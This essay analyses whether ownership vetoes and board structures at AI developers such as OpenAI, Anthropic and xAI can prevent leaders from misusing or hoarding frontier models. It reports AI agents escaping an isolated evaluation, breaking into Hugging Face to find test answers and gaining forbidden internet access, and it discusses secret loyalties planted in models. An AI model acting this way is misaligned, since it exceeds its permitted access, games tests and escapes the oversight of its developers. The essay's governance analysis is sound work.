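In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. It was in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company withdrew it.

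In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation and in breach of company policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and review changes to them more carefully.

In July, users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's posts before answering questions on some contested political subjects. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. The company said the model had information about who had built it and, when a user asked for its opinion, looked up what xAI or Musk had said.

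In the February and May cases, one person steered a model that millions of people use just by editing some text, and xAI's internal checks didn't stop it. But if the company's explanations are right, the leadership didn't order either change, and neither case is evidence that anyone was seeking power. Outsiders had no way to check those explanations.

The July case shows that a model can defer to its owner without anybody arranging it, so an outsider who catches a model favouring its owner can't conclude that someone planned it. A leader who had planted a loyalty could also claim that nobody arranged it, and the claim would sound just as plausible.

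Davidson took a harsher view, telling AXRP that Musk was altering Grok's prompts to promote political views he liked. He gave this as an example of a leader using AI to extend his influence. xAI's accounts of the three episodes don't support his claim. Even if the claim were true, an owner who gives a product an obvious political slant is doing what newspaper owners have long done, though a slant is more dangerous when readers can't see it.

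In all three cases, people outside xAI found the problem because they could use Grok and compare its answers. If only the leadership uses a model, outsiders cannot check it this way.

### Employees who traded on inside knowledge

In early 2026 Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", where people bet on future events. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in WIRED, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information, on the theory that their bets make the odds more accurate.

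A case at Google involves much more money but is unproven. US authorities charged Michele Spagnuolo, an information security engineer, with using inside information about what people were searching for to bet on the prediction market Polymarket. They say he made more than $1 million, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

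The OpenAI case shows that at least one person inside a leading developer used confidential knowledge for private purposes. It doesn't show that anyone used an unreleased model this way, and the Google charges concern search data. Neither person ran their company, and nothing suggests that either wanted power as well as money.

OpenAI investigated and dismissed one of its own employees, but if the suspect were the chief executive, the investigators' jobs would depend on the suspect unless the board stepped in. A leader also might not need confidential information, since trading on a model's reading of public documents may not break any insider trading rule.

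No public case shows the leader of an AI developer using an unreleased model to gain political power. Perhaps nobody has tried. But other misuse cases that became public left traces that outsiders or an employer could follow, and a careful leader would leave fewer.

### Where the veto fails

A typical ownership veto fails at the first of the four questions for every use described here. If drafters added all these uses to the list, the veto would usually fail at the second question.

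| Use | Where a veto that listed it would fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on a model's analysis | Question 2 (notice) | The trades look like anyone else's, and a regulator may see a pattern only after the leader has the money |
| Planning a political campaign | Question 2, or question 3 (use) | Advice leaves little outward trace, and the holder may belong to the party that benefits |
| Persuading people through a public product | Question 2 | Users may spot the slant, but only once they have seen the answers |
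| Breaking into computers | Question 2 | The victim may discover the break-in late and not know who was behind it |
| Running an unannounced model inside the company | Question 2 | There is no customer, and few employees need to know |
| Planting a secret loyalty | Question 2 | The people responsible want the model to pass its tests |
| Supplying a secretly loyal model to a customer | Question 2 | The holder can see the contract but not the loyalty |

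The companies control most of the information that could change these answers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded from OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff that AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If so, they can withhold news of deliberate misuse at least as easily as news of an accident.

Private use can go on for months, giving the holder more than one chance to hear of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each week there is a 1 percent chance that an employee tells the holder. The chance that the holder finds out within a year is then 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 percent. But if the executive is trying to win an election ten weeks away, the chance that the holder finds out before polling day is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. The possibility of a leak is therefore a poor substitute for advance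 notice, because a holder who learns of the campaign after the election can forbid another one but can't undo the result.

The veto can fail to stop political misuse even if its holder knows about it. A president who held the veto personally, as Trump does at US Steel, would have little reason to object if the developer's leaders were secretly using its models to help the president's party. A government may be the wrong holder of a veto meant to prevent this misuse, or at least should not be the only one.

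Adding these uses to the list is also harder than the table suggests. A trigger for "political use" would have to distinguish a secret campaign from the lobbying that most large companies do. Davidson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with developers' rules for their models, since some misuse is hard to tell apart from legal activity and the pattern may become visible only across many sessions. A trigger for hacking would have to let security staff look for flaws without asking the government each time.

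Davidson and colleagues do recommend a kind of veto. They want contracts between developers and governments to include the power to block particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and they suggest that regulation could require approval before some of these begin. Such a right would apply specifically to the dangerous activity, so it could satisfy the first question, but it would not answer the second.

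## Leaders who keep the strongest capabilities in-house

Capability hoarding is the hardest of the three routes for a veto to stop, because the veto holder can know all about it and still have nothing to refuse. A veto preserves the status quo by blocking an action, which doesn't help when leaders want to preserve the status quo by keeping their best model to themselves.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January that is clearly better than anything on sale. The year might go like this:

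- In January, the leadership postpones the release to allow more safety testing.
- In February, it moves some computing power from customers to the research department.
- In March, it cuts the number of employees with access from 900 to 60, to reduce the risk of theft.
- In April, the remaining users put the model to work on building its successor.
- In September, the successor is ready, and the company never releases the January model because it is out of date.

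Each step has an ordinary explanation, and most of the steps are omissions or small changes in who gets what. By September, the leaders have two models that nobody outside has used.

A charter could list any of these steps as a trigger, but a refusal wouldn't achieve much. If the holder refused the March cut in access, 900 employees could use the model instead of 60, but the public still couldn't. Refusing the January postponement wouldn't make anyone prepare the model for release. US Steel's promised investment raised the same problem.

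### How an internal model helps to build its successor

Keeping a model off the market costs a company revenue, so its leaders need a reason to do it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that the reason could be AI research. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that can do their work might expand a staff of hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling the model would give rivals the same help, so the leaders have a motive to keep it for internal use. The model then helps to build a better one, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

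Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold each year, and suppose that an internal model raises this to ninefold. The company would then make what used to be a year's progress in half a year, since 9^½ = 3. After two years, its algorithms would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 9 times at the old pace. This assumes a constant speed-up, whereas they expect each new model to add to it.

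Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this. They normally notice progress by using new products, or by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. A model kept in-house gives them no product to try, and better software can run on chips the company already has. The law doesn't solve this, because developers' duties apply mainly when they release a model, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Employees may not know much either. In the narrowest arrangement that Stix and colleagues consider, only the chief executive, and not the board, has access.

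The report acknowledges that it had little direct evidence of hoarding. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. Careful testing could explain both delays.

An obvious objection is that developers need revenue to pay for chips. Stix and colleagues reply that internal use could eventually be worth more than sales, but no developer has shown this. It seems more likely to me that a company would sell a good model and keep a better one for its own research than withdraw from the market completely.

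### What the 2026 evidence adds

By late 2026, evidence from inside a leading developer suggested that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

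The main measurement is that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent gains look too large.

A doubling matches the speed-up in the Apollo Research example, though the index measures overall capability and the example concerned algorithms alone. A doubling also implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that because progress also comes from more computing power for training, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing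 power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or roughly 4 to 9 times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimated that labour would have to rise about 10 times, and called this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models.

It is less clear whether the loop will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then speed up until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck.

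Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but leaders who were keeping the strongest capabilities for themselves could give the same reason.

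### How much is a lead worth?

METR also offers a way to put rough numbers on a lead. It measures a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a company's internal model is *t* months ahead of the best public model, its time horizon is longer by a factor of

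2^(t/3.6)

Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, which gives these figures:

| Lead over public models | Factor | Internal time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 153 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 272 hours |

With a nine-month lead, the internal model could complete tasks that take an expert almost four working weeks, while publicly available models could complete ones that take the expert three or four days.

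The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and that the internal model is further along the same curve as public models. The lead is relative to the best public model from any company, so a rival's release can shorten it immediately.

A constant lead gives a constant factor, so the factor grows only if the company progresses faster than the public frontier. Suppose the company starts three months ahead and moves 50 percent faster. Over the next year it makes 18 months' worth of progress while public models make 12, so its lead grows to nine months and the factor rises from 1.8 to 5.7. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't show that this is happening, because it compares the company with its own past, and other developers may have sped up too.

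The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the factor for a nine-month lead between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

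The factor is harder to interpret, because a model with 5.7 times the time horizon isn't 5.7 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly than the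 chart would suggest, so a nine-month lead may be worth less in messy, everyday work than the table implies. Time horizons also don't measure how much political influence a leader could gain.

A veto holder's biggest difficulty is estimating *t*, because METR's trend comes from public models and only the company knows how far ahead its internal ones are.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best-known decision to hold back a model was public from the start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. The company wanted to give defenders a head start, so it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux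 Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to use the Mythos preview, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports in April that unauthorised users had already gained access. By 1 September, the public could use Claude Fable 5.1. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models, while vetted users of Mythos face fewer restrictions.

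Many people read Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers, under Project Glasswing, as a safety measure. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him, and he thought the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026).

Others saw the decision as a concentration of capability. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, accepted that it may have been responsible but objected that a single private firm had made it without public deliberation or accountability. Just Security also called Anthropic's choices reasonable, but pointed out that no government could have stopped the company if it had chosen differently.

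These readings are compatible, since a sensible safety measure can still leave a few people with a capability that others lack. But an outsider who wants to know whether safety is the real reason can look for several signs:

- *Does the restriction match the danger?* A company worried about hacking has a reason to withhold help with hacking, but not help with accounting. The later split between Fable and Mythos fits the safety reading well.
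- *Do rivals get access?* Google builds competing models and was a launch partner. A company trying to shut out its competitors would hardly have invited it.
- *When does the restriction end?* In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company identified the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models find. That could justify a long delay, and a hoarder could use the same argument to extend one indefinitely.
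- *What does the company use the model for?* If its researchers use the model to build a successor while outsiders may only use it to look for security flaws, the company's lead can grow even if its safety concerns are sincere.

The last of the four signs is the most informative about hoarding, but it is also the only one outsiders can't observe. Judging by the other three, the Mythos case looks much more like a safety measure than an attempt to hoard.

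An ownership veto would have made no difference in April because there was no sale or transfer to block, although Anthropic's announcement would have given the veto holder all the notice it needed. A veto that covered large licences could have made matters worse, because it might have let the holder block Anthropic from sharing the model with its partners but not from keeping the model to itself.

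### OpenAI's unreleased model

In July 2026, the public learned about a model that OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model. That model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, and OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model.

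This is direct evidence that a leading developer runs very strong models it doesn't plan to sell, though not that it is hoarding them. OpenAI described the model as a research prototype, and no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But outsiders learned of the model only because it had broken into another company's computers. They would have no such clue if leaders used a model quietly for research.

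Information also spread slowly inside OpenAI. In late May, one team saw an agent use an improvised message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. A veto that relied on leaders to notify its holder would have failed here even if they had been entirely honest.

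The incident also shows a drawback of restricting access. Willison (2026) called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with its own open-source models, and OpenAI brought the company into its programme for trusted defenders only afterwards.

### Is there a moment to object?

A veto needs a triggering event that requires the company to ask for consent. The natural choice is a decision not to release a model, but leaders could avoid asking by never making that decision. Even if they had to ask, refusing consent would amount to ordering a release, and Mythos shows why that could be dangerous. A duty to share access with selected outsiders would be more precise, but it would be a requirement to act, not a veto.

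A company first uses a model internally before anyone would ask for permission to deploy it. Testing a model for safety also means using it, and a company may produce many versions during training. At OpenAI, agents were already getting around restrictions during training runs and evaluations.

Shifts in how computing power is used are easier to measure. A charter could require consent if the share used for internal research rose by more than 20 percentage points in a year. Small increases would be added together, as connected sales are under the Rolls-Royce articles. But leaders could start from a high share, or use the same computing power for a more secretive purpose.

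A capability threshold would target the danger directly. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. It is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. The private version of the same report said it was plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In November, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company had said only that it might do so very soon.

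A drafter could deal with some of this uncertainty by treating the threshold as crossed once an independent evaluator finds that it plausibly has been. Evaluators can make such findings, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. But the threshold is a rate of progress, which nobody can veto, so crossing it would have to trigger a veto over something else.

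The start of the next large training run is probably the best choice. It is a distinct event that uses a lot of computing power, and a company can stop it, as OpenAI did when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the Hugging Face incident. If a developer is nine months ahead and a refusal halts its progress for three months while public models keep improving, its lead falls to six months and the factor in the table falls from 5.7 to 3.2. But a government that wants its country's developer to stay ahead may not want to refuse.

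How much this trigger could achieve depends on whether progress requires ever larger training runs, which Davidson and others are unsure about. If it does, a holder who can block those runs has real power over the company's lead. If better software is enough, the leaders can keep improving their models without a run that needs consent. In either case, they can keep using the model they already have.

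## Whether a wider veto or control of the board would close the gap

Supporters of ownership tools have two good replies to these failures. The list of actions that trigger a veto can cover what a company does as well as what it sells. Alternatively, a holder who chooses the company's directors may not need a list, because directors can investigate anything and dismiss the chief executive. Governments and AI developers have tried both approaches.

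### Vetoes over conduct

The Brazilian government has held a golden share in Embraer, an aircraft maker, since it privatised the company in 1994. Embraer's bylaws give the government the usual vetoes, such as over a transfer of control. They also require the government's consent before the company creates or changes a military programme, helps others develop technology for one, or stops supplying maintenance and spare parts for military aircraft.

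The spare-parts trigger requires consent before supply stops, which has much the same effect as a duty to continue it. An AI developer's charter could likewise require consent before the company withdraws a model from security researchers who rely on it. This would apply only once the researchers had access, so it wouldn't make the company share a model it had kept to itself.

The Brazilian government would also learn of most acts that trigger its veto over Embraer's military business, even if Embraer told it nothing. A military aircraft takes years to develop and needs suppliers and a customer, which is often the Brazilian air force. An air force would soon notice if its spare parts stopped arriving. An AI developer, by contrast, can start using a model internally in an afternoon.

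A government that knows about an act may still allow it. In the best-known decision under its Embraer share, Brazil's government chose in January 2019 not to block Boeing's plan to buy 80 percent of Embraer's commercial aircraft business, though Boeing abandoned the deal the following year.

China combines a veto with a seat on the board. Under its system of special management shares, a state-backed fund typically buys about 1 percent of a technology company's domestic subsidiary and receives rights out of proportion to the stake. In 2021, for example, such a fund took 1 percent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to stock market filings by Weibo, a social network, a similar stake in one of its subsidiaries carried the right to appoint a director and to veto certain decisions about content.

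These shares do give the state influence over everyday conduct, and a director can ask questions that an outside veto holder can't. But that conduct is mostly what platforms show to the public, and an official can check whether Weibo is carrying a banned post by opening the app. China's internet regulator, which helped to set up the funds, can also order platforms to remove posts or suspend their services, so it is hard to tell how much of the companies' obedience comes from the shares. The Chinese system is also a warning about giving a government this much say over a company's daily business, because the state uses its influence over platforms largely for censorship.

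### A clause for internal deployment

A drafter who wanted a conduct veto over an AI developer's unreleased models might write something like this:

1. *Consent.* The company shall not begin internal deployment of a covered model without the holder's prior written consent.
2. *Covered model.* A model is covered if its time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, is at least twice that of the best model that any company offers to the public. Every version counts, including versions without refusals and versions with extra tools.
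3. *Internal deployment.* This means any use inside the company, including research on other models. It does not include safety testing on isolated machines that uses less than 2 percent of the company's computing power.
4. *Measurement.* An evaluator whom the holder appoints shall test every model under development once a month and before internal deployment begins.
5. *Notice.* The company shall give the holder 20 business days' notice, with the test results, the intended uses, the people who will have access and the computing power they will use. Silence is not consent.

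The definition is the easiest part. A factor of two corresponds to a lead of about 3.6 months. The threshold rises as public models improve, so nobody has to rewrite it each year. An error that affects the internal and public models equally cancels out of the ratio.

But the definition has gaps. A company can take a model out of the clause by releasing it, which is good if the model is safe but dangerous if it can break into most of the world's computers. A version of a public model without its refusals has roughly the same time horizon as the public version, so an executive could use it to plan a political campaign without coming near the threshold.

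Measurement is possible, because developers already test their models against thresholds of this kind. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from its own evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the critical level, regardless of plans for deployment, so a threshold can apply long before a release.

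In that case, though, OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and chose to publish its conclusion. It also controls the policy, and eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There were good reasons for a rewrite, but a veto that used the company's definitions would let the leadership decide what needs consent. The sample clause avoids this by setting the threshold in the charter and having the holder's evaluator run the tests. The evaluator still depends on the leadership to hand over every model, including any that only a few engineers know about.

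Notice is harder still, because leaders who want to deploy a covered model in secret won't send it. Suppose the holder then has a 1 in 10 chance of finding out in time, perhaps because the evaluator spots something odd. With the other factors as in the earlier examples, the chance that the veto stops the deployment is

1 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

If honest leaders gave notice 95 percent of the time, the same clause would stop an unwanted deployment with a probability of 1 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72. The clause is about nine times as effective against leaders who follow the rules as against those who don't. To have an even chance of stopping the secret deployment, the holder would need a notice factor of 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.95), or about 0.66. A longer trigger list wouldn't help, because it could raise only the first factor, which is already 1.

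The clause also does little once the holder has consented. The holder could agree to a limited deployment, much as OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first, but someone would then have to check that the leaders stayed within the limits. If the clause instead required consent for each use, the holder would receive thousands of requests a day and would probably approve them without reading them.

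The figure of 0.1 may be too low, since a monthly visit from an evaluator might turn up a good deal. But the visits are a step towards monitoring, and the duty to report intended uses is an affirmative mandate. The veto would achieve little without these measures, which would help even a government that had no veto.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

A holder who controls the board doesn't have to list every kind of misuse in advance. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has unusually complete control of this kind. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation holds 26 percent of the equity, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), but its special shares give it power over every seat on the company's board.

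According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit foundation, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It also has an ordinary ownership veto over six kinds of act, including selling material assets, changing the company's mission and creating new shares that carry votes for directors.

Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee is to have a different kind of power, an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

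A committee that can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, even when no transaction is pending, has much more power than a typical golden share gives its holder. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the restructuring, called this encouraging and noted Kolter's testimony that the company had not pushed back.

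The committee's power over internal use is less clear. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which could include a model that never leaves the company. But the only drastic measure the memorandum names is halting a release. The committee's authority beyond that depends on what counts as "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of those words nor the contract that gives the committee its approval right. An executive who used a model to plan a Senate campaign could argue that this was a political matter outside the committee's remit.

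OpenAI's policies leave a similar doubt. The Preparedness Framework applies to models deployed internally. Under it, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the decisions, so the leadership makes the first decision about its own use of a model. In May 2026 OpenAI added a narrower Frontier Governance Framework. A breach of that framework can bring penalties under California law, but it largely concerns external deployment.

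The committee also relies on the leadership for information. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the board. If the chief executive doesn't tell the board about a private project, Kolter won't hear about it there either. The committee could investigate for itself, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

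The break-in at Hugging Face was the first severe test of this arrangement. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. These were safety and security decisions by any ordinary reading, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about them. The committee is overseeing the investigation, which is useful, but its oversight of the incident came after the agents had done the damage.

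Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so overruling the company would largely fall to the people who run it. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a restructuring term intended to reduce this overlap, which requires at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. Kolter therefore has an ally without the same conflict, but they do not have a majority.

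The attorneys general who negotiated these terms kept some powers for themselves, but these too mainly concern corporate changes. The foundation must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a proposal at the foundation's expense. There is no equivalent notice or budget for a new internal model. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A well-briefed official could ask about internal use then, but only the company would know whether the answers were complete.

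### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has divided power over its board between its founders and an outside body. The company became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, but no more than 49.9 percent of general votes in total |
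| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of general votes, including the election of three directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |

The founders' single Class F share has a number of votes that adjusts so that its percentage of the total never changes. If all the Class A shares together have V votes, the Class F share has (0.501 / 0.499) × V, or about 1.004V. When Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the founders gain just over a billion votes. They can therefore keep control while giving away or selling almost all of their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026)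 reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake.

If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The founders lose that share once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public investors can't outvote them in any general vote.

The trust is the main check on the founders. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its purpose is to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the trust's four directors vote together, they can outvote the founders' three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a company's board selects and oversees its leadership, especially the chief executive. The trust therefore has an indirect way to remove even Dario Amodei, the chief executive and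 a founder.

The founders could also overrule the trust if the employees joined them, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees might refuse, since many joined Anthropic because they care about safety, but refusing would mean opposing the people who run their company. Employees also lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so anyone who did so in protest couldn't vote afterwards.

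Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, described this as a failsafe that protected stockholders. Fortune (2026) called it a kill switch. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so outsiders can now study the rules, but they still have to guess whether the trustees would use them against the founders.

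A trust entitled to appoint a majority of the board may also lack that majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. The other three directors were Amodei, Daniela Amodei (the company's president) and an investors' representative. The chief executive had the casting vote in a 3–3 split, unless the vote involved a conflict of interest. For about five months, then, the trust could have outvoted the founders only by persuading one of the other directors.

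The trust receives advance notice of some important acts. According to loops, under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The first trigger is better than those in most golden shares because it covers the models themselves. But it applies only when a model is transferred elsewhere, so it would not cover a founder who uses the model inside the company.

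The trustees have a better tool for that case: their agreement with the company lets them request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company can withhold it for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. If a trustee suspected an executive of using Claude to plan a political campaign, they could ask for records of the executive's sessions. Customer confidentiality would be a weak excuse for refusing, since no customer took part.

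This right is weaker than monitoring because a trustee has to suspect something before using it. The company could also supply a summary that omitted the relevant sessions, and the trustee might not notice. The trustees also have other work. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be unfair, but people with such careers are unlikely to spend much time reading server logs.

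Even a well-informed board might not get to decide. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to Anthropic's board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If the prospectus leaves open whether the board decides on a public release, which everyone can see, a director can hardly count on hearing about a private use.

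### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, before either structure reached its present form, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

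The people involved still disagree about the reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. An independent review for the new board instead found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. Taylor, who by then chaired the board, cited the review in reply to Toner.

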